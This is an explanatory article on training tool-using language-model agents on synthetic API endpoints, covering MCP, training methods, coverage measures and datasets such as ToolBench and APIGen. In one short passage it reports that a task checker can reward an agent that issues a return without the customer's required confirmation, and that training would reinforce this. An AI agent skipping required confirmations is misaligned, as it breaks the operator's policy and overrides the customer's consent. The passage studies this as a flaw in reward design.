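# Synthetic API environments for training tool-using agents: what they cover and whether the skills carry over to real APIs

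## How a language model calls an API and is trained to do it

An application programming interface (API) is a set of operations that one piece of software offers to another. A shop's order system, for example, might offer operations to look up an order, cancel it or change its delivery address. Each operation, with its name, parameters and response, is called an endpoint. Human programmers used to write nearly all the code that calls endpoints, but language models now make many of these calls themselves during a conversation or a longer task. An endpoint that a developer makes available to a model is usually called a tool, and a model that calls tools repeatedly, reading each response before making the next call, is a tool-using agent.

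Developers train models to call APIs on large collections of endpoints. Most of these endpoints are synthetic, meaning that generated code or another language model produces the responses instead of a production service. No collection includes every API an agent will need to call, and production APIs change after training ends. Whether skills learned on synthetic endpoints carry over to real ones depends on what a model learns when it is trained to call tools.

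### One call from start to finish

Suppose a customer of an online shop wants to return the water bottle from order #W2890441. The application that runs the agent sends the model the customer's message together with a list of tools, the candidate set. Each tool in the list comes with a tool schema, which is machine-readable text giving the tool's name, purpose and parameters. The schema of an order-lookup endpoint might look like this:

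```json
{
  "name": "get_order",
  "description": "Return the status and items of one order.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Order number, including the leading #"
      }
    },
    "required": ["order_id"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

(This schema is made up for illustration. The order and the bottle come from a simulated shop that Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built to test customer-service agents.)

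The model receives the schema as text. OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*, explains that the company's API inserts the definitions into the system message, the instructions that precede the conversation, in a syntax the model was trained on. The definitions take up context and are billed like any other input. For an unfamiliar endpoint, the model relies almost entirely on these definitions, and otherwise on what it retained from similar endpoints in training.

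Models find it harder to choose the right tool from a long list, so OpenAI suggests offering fewer than 20 tools at the start of a turn and letting the model search for others when it needs them. In *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026), the model is given between 6 and 37 tools for each test task, 15.2 on average, while a correct solution needs about four. The others are distractors from similar categories.

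By default the model can respond with no call, one call or several. (A developer can also force a call, which takes away the option of declining.) For the customer with the water bottle, a valid call is:

```json
{"name": "get_order", "arguments": {"order_id": "#W2890441"}}
```

So far the model has only written structured text, and nothing has happened in the shop. The application then parses the text, runs the matching code or sends a request over the network, and appends the result to the conversation. The call is valid because its name is in the candidate set, the required parameter is present and has the right type, and there are no extra parameters. Providers can enforce all of this by restricting what the model can generate. Cohere's *Parameter types for tool use (function calling)*, for instance, promises no invented tool or parameter names, no missing required parameters and no wrong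 types. But these checks cover only the form of the call, so one with the order number #W9999999 would pass them all even if no such order existed.

The shop's response, cut down to the fields that matter, could be:

```json
{
  "order_id": "#W2890441",
  "status": "delivered",
  "items": [
    {"name": "Water Bottle", "item_id": "2366567022", "price": 54.04}
  ]
}
```

In Yao and colleagues' simulated shop, the tool for returning a delivered order takes an order number, a list of item numbers and a payment method. The response above contains the order and item numbers but no payment method, so the model must make another call to find it or ask the customer. If the model guesses, the shop returns an error. The shop's written policy also requires the customer's confirmation before the return goes through, but the return tool has no parameter for this confirmation. The full record of the episode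 (the request, the model's reasoning, its calls, the responses and the final answer) is called a trajectory.

Much of the difficulty lies in these later decisions. Bandi and colleagues ran 20 models on 1,000 tasks and used an automated classifier to diagnose roughly 6,900 failures. Problems with the call itself (malformed parameters, the wrong tool, no call at all, or a failed recovery from an error) made up 36.7%. In the rest, the model misunderstood the task, stopped before it had enough evidence, or drew the wrong answer from correct tool output. The exact split depends on the classifier, but it suggests that tool use involves more than writing well-formed calls.

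### What MCP standardises

Developers long had to write a separate connection between each AI application and each service. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) replaces these connections with a common format. Anthropic introduced it in late 2024, and *MCP-Universe* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI and Google also committed to it.

The project's architecture overview, Model Context Protocol (2026), describes three participants. A host is the AI application. A server is a program that offers tools and may run on the user's machine or remotely. The host creates one client for each server to maintain the connection. The host sends a `tools/list` request through each client, receives the schemas and merges the tools of all connected servers into one registry for the model. When the model produces a call, the host routes it to the right server as a `tools/call` request and passes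 the result back to the model.

MCP also specifies how servers report errors. The specification's *Tools* page (Model Context Protocol, 2026) separates protocol errors, such as a call to an unknown tool, from tool execution errors, such as a departure date in the past. The server returns an execution error as an ordinary result with an error flag and, ideally, a message the model can use to correct the call.

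Since July 2026 the protocol has had no sessions. A server that needs to keep state between calls returns an identifier, which the model has to include in later calls. In the specification's example, a tool named `create_basket` returns a `basket_id`, which the model then passes to `add_item`. The release announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026), claims that this works better than session state hidden in the connection because the identifier is visible to the model, but it gives no measurements. The model is now partly responsible for keeping track of state, so training has to cover this.

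The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets each server's developer choose which tools to offer, how finely to divide them, what the descriptions say and whether to publish a schema for the output. The specification requires servers to validate inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls, but it sets no common limits or wording for refusals. Tool names only have to be unique within a server, so two servers can each offer a `search` tool that takes different parameters and searches different things. The host decides which tools the model sees. Learning the MCP format therefore lets a model send requests to any compliant server, but doesn't teach it what a particular tool does.

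### Learning from trajectories and learning from outcomes

Most work on tool use relies on two training methods, which are easier to compare with some notation from the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026). The environment has a state that the agent cannot see directly, such as the order database in the shop. At step *t* the agent takes an action *a*ₜ, which is a tool call or a message, and receives an observation, such as the shop's response. The history *h*ₜ is everything before *a*ₜ. The model is a policy π, which assigns a probability π(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ) to each possible next action.

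Supervised fine-tuning works from recorded trajectories. Typically a stronger "teacher" model attempts many tasks, developers discard the bad attempts, and training adjusts the student model to make the teacher's actions more probable. In symbols, it minimises

−Σₜ log π(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ)

where the sum runs over the teacher's actions. Developers usually leave the tool responses out of the sum, since the model should learn to read them and not to write them. The method is comparatively cheap and stable, and no endpoint has to be running while the student trains. Its weakness is that the student sees only the histories that the teacher produced. If the teacher never mistyped an order number, the data contain no example of recovering from one, and the student's first slip of that kind puts it in unfamiliar territory. Li and colleagues add that a fixed dataset has a fixed difficulty: tasks that are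 too easy soon stop improving the model, and tasks that are too hard can destabilise training.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks itself, and a checker scores the outcome of each attempt. Yao and colleagues built such a checker for evaluation, and the same design can supply a training reward. It gives a score of 1 if the final database exactly matches the single correct outcome and the agent's messages contain the facts the customer asked for, and 0 otherwise. The agent can word its messages freely and look up records in any order.

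A common way to turn such scores into a training signal is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt with the group. If *r* is an attempt's reward, μ the group's mean reward and σ its standard deviation, the attempt's advantage is

(*r* − μ) / (σ + δ)

with δ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes the actions in attempts with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so. Take eight attempts at the bottle return, of which two succeed. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight succeed, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the rewards teach the model nothing. Reinforcement learning thus needs tasks that the current model solves some of the time, in addition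 to tasks with a reliable checker.

Yao and colleagues point out that the checker can give a score of 1 to an agent that breaks the shop's policy, for example by issuing the return without asking the customer to confirm. This error makes a test score slightly inaccurate, but it is worse in a training reward, because training would reinforce the skipped confirmation along with everything else in the successful attempt.

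### Why laboratories train on synthetic endpoints

Reinforcement learning also needs an environment that can respond to many calls. The reference solutions in MCP-Atlas average just under ten calls. At that length, one pass through a thousand tasks, with eight attempts at each, takes about 80,000 calls, most of them from a model that is still making mistakes.

Production services are not set up for training agents. *SynthTools* (Castellani, Ye and colleagues, 2025) notes that each API requires its own access key, providers impose quotas and rate limits, and interfaces change or disappear. Li and colleagues also cite cost, safety and privacy. Side effects are perhaps the most obvious problem, since an agent practising on real services would issue real refunds and send real emails.

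The state must also be reset between attempts, because GRPO's comparison makes sense only if all the attempts in a group start from the same position. In the shop that Yao and colleagues simulated, a customer can return a delivered order only once. If the first attempt returned the bottle in a real shop, the second would start with an order already marked for return, and their scores would not be comparable. In a simulated shop, the developers can restore the database. Live data causes a related problem in testing. Of the 84 automatic checks Luo and colleagues wrote for their benchmark, 48 have to fetch the correct answer at test time because it keeps changing.

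Synthetic endpoints remove these obstacles but are somewhat less authentic. Some developers use a partly synthetic setup, keeping the documentation of real APIs, such as those in the large ToolBench collection, and having a language model simulate the responses. Castellani and colleagues generate the tools as well, which allowed them to release 73,883 tools across 100 fields.

### The benchmarks that recur

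Claims about tool use rest on a handful of benchmarks, and they differ in whether a real service stands behind the tools.

τ-bench is simulated. Python functions read and write the databases of a fictional shop and a fictional airline, and a language model plays the customer. τ²-bench, also simulated, adds 114 telecom tasks in which, as *MUA-RL* (2025) describes them, the user can call tools as well as the agent.

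AppWorld simulates nine everyday applications, including Gmail, Amazon and Spotify. According to *ProST* (2025), it has 457 APIs and data for about 100 fictitious users, and 417 of its 750 tasks form a separate test set with apps and APIs that don't appear in its training tasks.

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that is mostly offline. It checks many calls by comparing their syntactic structure with a correct answer, which requires no service. It also includes multi-step tasks with a stored state and requests on which the model should abstain. The fourth version includes web search (EvalScope, *BFCL v4*), and some parts need external API keys (NVIDIA, *Agentic Benchmarks*), so part of the benchmark probably reaches live services.

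MCP-Universe runs its 231 tasks on 11 live MCP servers with 133 tools, including those for Google Maps, GitHub and Yahoo Finance. MCP-Atlas, by Bandi and colleagues, has 1,000 tasks on 36 live servers with 220 tools, and agents encounter real rate limits and temporary outages. However, Bandi and colleagues fix the version of each server and restart it between runs, so the tool schemas stay the same even when the underlying data change.

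## How large the space of APIs is and what it means to cover it

Nobody has a full count of the world's APIs, but partial counts show that there are many. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) found 177,436 public MCP tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. The total keeps growing, increasingly with help from language models. Stein detected AI assistance in 6% of the new servers of January 2025 and in 62% of those of February 2026. A single vendor can account for thousands of endpoints. *TheMCPCompany* (Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues, 2025) contains 18,505 MCP tools built for five workplace services, 16,837 of them for Microsoft's cloud platform Azure. Neither count includes the servers that companies run only for their own staff.

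### What multiplies

Each endpoint accepts many different calls. The tools that Esfandiarpoor and colleagues built take 5.5 arguments on average and up to 39, and more than a fifth of them take at least one list or nested object. An endpoint with 39 arguments would accept 2³⁹ different calls, about 550 billion, even if every argument were a yes/no switch. Real arguments include dates, free text and amounts of money, so the true number has no useful upper limit.

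The effect of a call also depends on the state stored behind the endpoint, so the same call can succeed once and then fail. *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (Szot, Abnar and colleagues, 2026) treats state as a separate dimension. Its generator can replace only the database and keep the task's instruction and tools the same.

The space grows further when the order of calls matters. With 16,000 endpoints, slightly fewer than Azure has, an agent making three calls can choose among 16,000³, or about 4.1 trillion, ordered sequences, even before counting parameter values. Szot and colleagues generated 458,752 training tasks. If each task exercised a different three-call sequence, a set of that size would cover about one sequence in nine million. Longer trajectories would increase coverage, but it would remain small. A ten-call trajectory contains 120 ordered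 triples if the calls need not be adjacent, and with 120 new triples per task the set would still cover only about one in 74,000.

The candidate set that the host assembles also varies. Ten distractors drawn from 16,000 endpoints can form about 3 × 10³⁵ different sets. Some of these are much harder than others because they contain near-duplicates, such as GitLab's `gitlab_search_all` and `gitlab_search_issues`. Versions multiply the total again, since a three-call task has eight combinations of versions if every endpoint has an old and a new version in use.

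The count of 4.1 trillion sequences overstates the problem in one respect, because most of them combine calls that no one would need to make together, such as deleting a storage account, looking up a chat room and then merging a code change. The 10,472 endpoints of Szot and colleagues belong to 64 simulated apps, and each task stays inside one app. The median app has 144 endpoints, so it has about 3 million possible three-call sequences. If all 64 apps were that size, 458,752 tasks with one sequence each would cover about one in 400 of the possible sequences.

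Sullivan, Hartmann and Koller (2025), in *Procedural Environment Generation for Tool-Use Agents*, narrow the space differently. They give every input and output a specific type, such as a month name or a hotel rating, and add a call to a sequence only if the user's request or an earlier call supplies the types it needs. They also drop any call whose output doesn't contribute to the final answer. Both rules also exclude some sensible sequences. The first excludes reading a calendar in one app and booking a train in another, and the second excludes updating two unrelated records.

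### Two unfamiliar APIs

Even the pruned space contains far too many APIs to include them all, so developers who want a training set to "cover" APIs must mean something weaker than that. Two invented APIs, both absent from training, help distinguish the possible meanings.

One API belongs to a public library. `find_loans` takes a card number and returns the reader's loans, each with an identifier and a due date. `renew_loan` takes a loan identifier and renews the loan unless another reader has reserved the book.

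The other API belongs to a freight company. `hold_slot` takes a depot and a weight, reserves a loading slot and returns a code. `confirm_slot` takes the code and has to follow within 90 seconds, or the hold lapses. The schema describes the weight as an integer but doesn't specify the unit, which is hundreds of kilograms.

The most literal kind of coverage is listing, which means the training set contains every endpoint, or every endpoint with every input, state and order of calls. By this standard, neither the library's API nor the freight company's is covered, and neither is any endpoint published after training. Listing doesn't distinguish the library, which closely resembles the shop, from the freight company, which doesn't. It is still a sensible standard for an agent that will only ever use a few known endpoints.

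### Covering every interaction of a few factors

Software testers faced the same problem of having too many cases to test long before language models called APIs. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), starts from the observation that most failures depend on only a few inputs. For example, a router might fail only when it uses a particular protocol and traffic exceeds a certain volume. To find the fault, a tester needs one test that combines those two conditions, whatever the other settings are. Each test sets every input, so it checks many such combinations at once.

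A test suite has full *t*-way coverage if, for every choice of *t* parameters, every combination of their values appears in at least one test. A table of tests with this property is a covering array. Ten yes/no parameters have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 settings, but six tests are enough to cover every pair of values:

| Test | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
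| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Any two columns contain all four pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11 across the six rows. The table follows a construction in *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011). Test 1 sets every parameter to 0, which gives the pair 00. Each parameter is 1 in three of the other five tests, and there are ten ways to choose those three, one for each parameter. Any two of these sets share a test, because 3 + 3 is more than 5, and this gives the pair 11. Each set also includes a test that the other lacks, which gives 10 and 01. Six tests is the minimum for covering every pair with ten parameters, and covering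 every triple takes at least twelve.

The number of tests needed to cover every combination of values for any *t* parameters grows slowly as parameters are added, roughly in proportion to *v*ᵗ log *n* for *n* parameters with *v* values each. For a panel of 34 on/off switches, which has 17 billion settings, Kuhn and colleagues need 33 tests to cover every combination of three switches and 85 to cover every combination of four. The number of values per parameter matters far more, so testers group values first. One of the guide's examples is an access-control program that takes the time of day in minutes. Its behavior depends only on whether the time is before 9 am, during working hours or after 5 pm, so eight well-chosen times can stand for all 1,440 minutes.

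The required *t* is an empirical question. In a distributed database at NASA, a single parameter value triggered 67% of the failures, combinations of up to two values accounted for 93%, and combinations of up to three for 98%. No failure in the systems that Kuhn and colleagues examined required a combination of more than six values. But they warn that testing only pairs can miss 10% to 40% of bugs or more.

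The guide also applies the method to the order of events. Ten events have 3,628,800 possible orders, but 14 tests are enough to cover all six orders of every set of three events, with other events allowed in between.

For training data, the factors could be features of an episode instead of the parameters of one endpoint. An identifier may come from the user or from an earlier response. The stored state may permit the action or forbid it. The candidate set may or may not contain a near-duplicate. A developer can then measure what an existing training set lacks, since, as Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, point out, any set of tests covers some of the combinations, whether or not anyone designed it to. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues, in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, use this idea to compare two data sets and predict how a model trained on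 one will perform on the other. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines the measure as

|*D*ₜₑₛₜ \ *D*ₜᵣₐᵢₙ| / |*D*ₜₑₛₜ|

where each *D* is the set of *t*-way combinations that occur in the data, and the numerator counts those found in the test data but not in the training data. The result is 0 if training contains every combination and 1 if it contains none. The three yes/no features above have twelve pairs of values. If all twelve occur in deployment and training lacks one of them, say an identifier from an earlier response together with a near-duplicate tool, the measure is 1/12, or about 0.08.

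Interaction coverage works well for the library API. Renewing a reserved book combines an identifier from an earlier response with a state that forbids the action, and a training set can include that pair without including any library APIs. For the freight API, how well it works depends on whether anyone listed "the result expires" as a factor. If nobody did, the measure can be a perfect 0 even though the agent has never encountered a hold that expires. Interaction coverage is always relative to a list of factors that a person has to write.

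### Why one test can be enough when one example is not

A deeper problem with using a test design to choose training data is that one example per combination may not be enough. One test per combination is enough to find a fault in unchanging code, because the right combination of inputs triggers it, provided that the tester can recognise a wrong result. A programmer then repairs the fault. A training example only makes some actions slightly more probable, and the developer hopes that the change extends to cases that aren't in the data.

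Suppose that only test 4 in the table of six tests fails. The cause could be the combination of A and J, but it could also be D and H or E and G, because each of these pairs is on together only in test 4. A tester can run a few more tests to find out which pair is responsible, but a model trained on six episodes with these features gets no further episodes, and its training data doesn't favour the right explanation over the wrong ones.

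Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, measured how much repetition a model needs. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on an artificial task with three input symbols. A hidden random table maps the first two symbols to an intermediate symbol, and a second table combines that with the third symbol to give the answer. If two opening pairs lead to the same intermediate symbol, the model can in principle learn that they are interchangeable and apply what it has seen with one pair to the other.

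Chang and colleagues count the training contexts that show two fragments to be interchangeable. Two fragments are equivalent at strength *k* if swapping them leaves the answer unchanged in at least *k* contexts in the training data and never changes it. An unseen input lies within the *k*-coverage of the data if a chain of such swaps connects it to a training input. With 50 symbols and 5,000 training examples, the 1-coverage already included every test input whose component steps occurred in training. But one context per swap was not enough in practice. In models trained on 10,000 examples, accuracy rose steadily with *k*, and inputs with weak evidence lagged behind even after very long training. On inputs outside the coverage, accuracy stayed at chance, about 1 in 50, however long the training lasted.

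The experiment was designed to leave the models no other way to generalise, with random tables and no pretraining. A large pretrained model given `renew_loan` has been trained on a lot of text about libraries, so the chance-level result doesn't predict how it would perform. The finding about repetition is more relevant, because some combinations are also rare in API data. NIST has also published measures of how often each combination occurs in machine-learning data, which are closer to what learning requires than a record of whether each combination appears.

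The mismatch is most extreme for call order. Two tests are enough to cover both orders of every pair of events, however many events there are, because the second test can run through all the events in the reverse order of the first. Two trajectories of 16,000 calls each would cover every ordered pair of 16,000 endpoints, but no developer would expect a model to learn much from them. NIST's failure data don't carry over to agents either, because they concern mistakes in conventional programs. An agent's mistakes may depend on more factors at once, including the wording of the request and everything earlier in the conversation.

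### Matching the conditions of deployment

Robotics researchers usually think about coverage in terms of distributions. They train a controller in simulation, run it on a real machine and ask where the two differ. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, propose the same approach for language-model agents. If ψₛ(π) is the score of an agent π in simulation and ψᵣ(π) its score on the same measure in reality, the gap is

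*G*(π) = ψₛ(π) − ψᵣ(π)

Liu and colleagues trace the gap to four parts of the environment. Observations differ if real users make typing errors or write in other languages. The available actions differ if some of the real candidate tools overlap. Transitions, meaning what happens after a call, differ if real services time out or return incomplete data. Rewards differ if real calls cost money but training counted only correct answers.

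The main remedy Liu and colleagues borrow is domain randomisation, in which developers vary the simulated conditions so widely during training that the real conditions fall somewhere within the range. For tool use, this could mean random timeouts, reworded descriptions or extra tools with confusing names. Their paper sets out a research agenda, so for tool-using agents these ideas are mostly proposals.

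On this view, the library API is inside the training distribution if training included lookups, identifiers and refusals in roughly the mixture that the library produces. The freight API is outside it if the simulator changes only when the agent acts, because a hold can lapse without the agent doing anything. Adding simulated reservations that expire after random intervals would bring the freight API inside, even if none involved freight.

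Distribution coverage takes frequency into account, unlike a plain list of combinations, but it requires the developer to know something about deployment in advance. Randomisation reduces how much they need to know, though someone still has to decide what to randomise.

### Covering the skills that APIs share

In the most ambitious sense, a training set covers APIs if it exercises the skills common to using them, regardless of which individual APIs it includes. These skills include choosing a tool from its description, carrying an identifier from one response into the next call, correcting a call after an error and stopping once the task is done.

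The library API requires nothing else, but the freight API does. Passing the hold code to `confirm_slot` is the same skill as passing a `basket_id` to `add_item` in MCP's own example. Acting within 90 seconds is a less common skill but still a general one. The unit of weight, however, is a fact about one company, so an agent can't learn it by practicing on other APIs. At most, a general skill can make the agent notice that the unit is missing and ask.

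Skill coverage is also the hardest to measure. Developers can count the endpoints and combinations in a training set and calculate its error rates, but there is no agreed list of tool-use skills to count. They have to infer skill coverage from an agent's success on APIs left out of training. They also control quantities they hope are related to it, as Szot and colleagues do with the numbers of apps, tasks and databases.

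### The argument for synthetic training

Much of the case for synthetic endpoints rests on skill coverage. Sullivan and colleagues argue that building simulated APIs by hand is too slow, and that a large and varied set of generated tools helps a model to use tools it hasn't seen. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Nobody can list the space of APIs, so training has to rely on a sample.
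2. APIs share a small set of skills.
3. Training on diverse tools teaches those skills and not just the particular tools.
4. When the agent meets a new API, the schema and the responses supply whatever is specific to it.

If all four premises hold, it matters little whether the training endpoints were real. Developers need a substitute because they can't list every API, but the other premises are needed to show that synthetic endpoints are a good one.

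The counts above leave little doubt that the whole space can't be listed in full, but many agents don't need all of it. Usage is concentrated. In Stein's data, software development accounts for 67% of tools and 90% of server downloads, though downloads are a rough guide because Stein couldn't observe whether anyone called the tools afterwards. A company whose agent works with 30 known endpoints can simulate exactly those 30, so the size of the whole space doesn't matter to it. The argument therefore applies mainly to general-purpose agents, whose users may connect any server they like.

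Even if APIs share a small set of skills, those skills may be the easy part. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues gave models seven complex Azure tasks, such as repairing a broken web application, and even the strongest models they tested in 2025 failed almost completely. The agents misdiagnosed the fault, overlooked alternatives when one solution failed, or carried out only part of a solution. A user who asks for an application to be fixed doesn't mention identities or permissions, yet the fix may require the tool `list_managed_identities`. Knowing this takes experience with cloud platforms, which practice with shops and libraries doesn't provide. Seven tasks are a small sample and newer models may do better, but the objection doesn't depend on the exact score. If most of the difficulty is domain knowledge, covering the shared skills will help only with the rest.

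Diverse training may also teach patterns that real APIs don't share. A single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote all 64 apps of Szot and colleagues, so their 10,472 endpoints may have similar parameter names and error messages. The generated tools of Sullivan and colleagues return random values of the right type. For example, a tool that returns a price picks a number between 1 and 5,000, whatever the product, so training on such tools doesn't teach a model to notice an absurd price. In both cases the model being trained can do well by learning how the generator behaves, and more endpoints from the same generator would reinforce this. Developers need variety in the features that differ between synthetic and real APIs, which is harder to produce than a large number of tools.

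The last premise relies on the interface to supply the rest. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues consider this a strength of MCP, because each tool comes with a description that can teach a model to use it when needed. But a model can't read what the documentation omits, and a response corrects only the mistakes that the service detects. Suppose a freight company's API takes weights in units of 100 kilograms, but its documentation doesn't say so. An agent with 1,200 kilograms to ship should send 12. If it sends 1,200, the company may reject the request, which would be a useful hint, or it may reserve space for 120 tonnes and report success.

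A real example of calls that look right but don't work comes from multilingual tests. In results that Liu and colleagues cite, GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% with English requests to 28.5% with Chinese ones, and Qwen3-Next-80B's rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. The models often understood the request and chose the correct tool, but filled in parameter values in the user's language where the API expected a fixed convention, usually English.

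## Large API collections used as training data

The first large training sets for tool use came from public API catalogues. Researchers copied the documentation for thousands of endpoints, then had a language model write user requests that those endpoints could handle, along with the API calls to fulfil them. The best-known example is ToolBench, which Qin, Liang and colleagues built from 16,464 real endpoints (*ToolLLM*, 2023).

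### Building ToolBench

RapidAPI is a marketplace where developers publish APIs that users can try with a single access key. Qin and colleagues collected 10,853 services there, with 53,190 endpoints. They call a service a "tool" and an endpoint an "API". For each endpoint, they saved the description, parameters, sample code and an example response. They then called the endpoints and discarded those that didn't work, responded slowly, or returned error messages or raw web pages. This left 3,451 services with 16,464 endpoints, about 31% of the original endpoints.

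Qin and colleagues then generated requests from the endpoints. They sampled a few endpoints, gave ChatGPT the documentation and three example requests written by people, and asked for ten new requests that would each need several of those endpoints. Each request had to include the necessary parameter values, which ChatGPT made up. Random combinations of services rarely made sense, so for requests involving several services the researchers drew two to five from the same RapidAPI category, such as sports or finance, or from a finer grouping that RapidAPI calls a collection. They took at most three endpoints from each service. The prompt includes an example in which a user is naming a kitten after Kobe Bryant and needs cat facts, basketball news and a hotel in Houston for the party. After the researchers removed requests that relied on endpoints outside the sample, nearly 200,000 remained.

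ChatGPT then tried to complete each request by calling the real endpoints. The usual method, ReAct, alternates reasoning with calls until the task is finished, so an early bad call can ruin the later steps. Qin and colleagues instead used a tree search. When the model abandons an approach, the search returns to an earlier step, shows the model what it has already tried and asks for something different. It stops at the first path that produces a valid answer, which limits the cost. In a preliminary test, the tree search raised ChatGPT's success rate from 35.3% to 63.8%, compared with 44.5% for repeating ReAct until it had cost the same amount. The researchers kept the 126,486 successful paths and report 469,585 real API calls.

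Finally, Qin and colleagues used these trajectories for supervised fine-tuning of LLaMA-2 7B, a small open model, and called the result ToolLLaMA. API responses were often too long for the model, so they doubled its context to 8,192 tokens and shortened any response of more than 1,024 tokens by removing fields that ChatGPT had judged unimportant. If the response was still too long, they cut off the end.

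### ToolLLaMA on unseen tools

Qin and colleagues tested ToolLLaMA on new requests for services from the training data, on new services in familiar categories, and on services from categories absent from training. These are the percentages of requests that each model passed when using the tree search:

| Test requests | ToolLLaMA | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One service, seen in training | 57.0 | 54.5 | 60.0 |
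| One service, unseen, from a seen category | 61.0 | 65.0 | 71.5 |
| One service, from an unseen category | 62.0 | 60.5 | 67.0 |
| Several services from one category, seen | 77.0 | 75.0 | 79.5 |
| Several services from one category, unseen | 77.0 | 71.5 | 77.5 |
| Several services from one collection, seen | 66.0 | 62.0 | 71.0 |

ToolLLaMA did no worse on unseen API categories than on services it had trained on, and it roughly matched ChatGPT, which had produced its training data. Qin and colleagues conclude that the model can use a new API given only its documentation.

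But the test was easier than it sounds, because each model received the correct endpoints for the request and didn't have to find them among thousands. ChatGPT wrote both the training and test requests, using the same method. It also did the scoring, and its rules count some failures as passes, such as when an agent tries every endpoint, learns nothing useful and gives up. Human annotators agreed with its pass judgements 87.1% of the time. ToolLLaMA also depended heavily on being able to retry. With ReAct, which follows only one course of action, its average pass rate fell from 66.7% to 29.0%.

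The results are good evidence that a small model can learn to follow the documentation of another RapidAPI endpoint. Qin and colleagues also tested ToolLLaMA on APIBench, a collection of machine-learning models from outside RapidAPI. ToolLLaMA chose the right call 86% to 89% of the time when given the correct documentation, but only 17% to 51% of the time when a search program had to find it.

### Five other collections

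Tang, Deng and colleagues (2023) built the training data for *ToolAlpaca* without working endpoints. They took names and short introductions from public-apis, an online list of more than 1,400 APIs, and had ChatGPT invent the detailed documentation. Language models then played the user, the assistant and the API. After filtering, the collection had 3,938 examples for 426 tools, with an average of 4.85 functions per tool. The larger of the two models trained on it scored 70.0% on unseen simulated tools and 61.4% on 11 real APIs, compared with 16.0% and 12.3% before training. When the researchers kept the number of examples constant but spread them over 400 tools instead of 10, accuracy rose from 51% to 70%, early evidence that variety matters as well as quantity.

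APIBench, introduced in *Gorilla* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), covers only machine-learning models, drawn from three online libraries. Each of its 1,645 entries is a line of code that loads a model, and GPT-4 wrote ten requests per entry. A program checks the syntax of the model's call against the reference without running it. The researchers divided the pairs of requests and calls into training and test sets, so the same entry can appear in both with differently worded requests. Their fine-tuned model got 59% to 84% of calls right, depending on the library, with no documentation in its prompt. The base model got none right, so the fine-tuned one was probably recalling entries it had learned. Such recall is useful for a fixed catalogue but is little evidence that the model can use new APIs.

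Basu, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2024), in *API-BLEND*, argue that purely synthetic data lacks variety, and they start instead from language that people wrote or annotated. They converted five older data sets for voice assistants and dialogue systems into 159,476 training examples. Annotators had already marked what the speaker wanted and the relevant details, such as a departure city. Basu and colleagues turned the speaker's request into an API name and the details into parameters. No service exists behind these APIs, and 59% of the examples come from one of the five data sets.

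*APIGen* (Liu, Hoang and colleagues, 2024) started with ToolBench's 16,464 endpoints and removed those that had badly parsed documentation, took no parameters or no longer responded. It added 134 Python functions to the 3,539 endpoints that remained. Language models wrote requests and calls, and each example had to pass three checks. A program had to confirm that the call was well formed, the call had to run successfully on the real endpoint, and another language model had to judge that the result served the request. Of 40,000 examples from the strongest generator, 84% passed, compared with 34% from the weakest. The released set contains about 60,000 examples from the two strongest generators.

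The checks seem to matter, since adding rejected examples back into the training data lowered scores. Training on the verified data raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on the Berkeley leaderboard (BFCL) from about 40% to 86%, which placed it sixth in June 2024. But the researchers took their four types of request from that leaderboard, so part of the gain may come from practising the test's format.

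*ToolACE* has the largest number of endpoints, all of them synthetic. Weiwen Liu and colleagues (2024) generated its 26,507 APIs in 390 domains through a process they call self-evolution synthesis. Several language-model agents then produced dialogues that used these APIs.

| Collection | Endpoints | Domains | Real tools? | Calls executed? | Calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench | 16,464 | 49 | Yes | Yes | 1–5 |
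| ToolAlpaca | About 2,000 | 50 | Real names, invented interfaces | No, a model simulated responses | 1.66 on average |
| APIBench | 1,645 | 1 (machine learning) | Yes | No | 1 |
| API-BLEND | Converted from five data sets | Flights, music, reminders and others | No | No | 1.2–2.4 on average, depending on source |
| APIGen | 3,673 | 21 | Yes | Yes | One or more, in a single response |
| ToolACE | 26,507 | 390 | No | No | Varies |

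### Why the endpoint count overstates breadth

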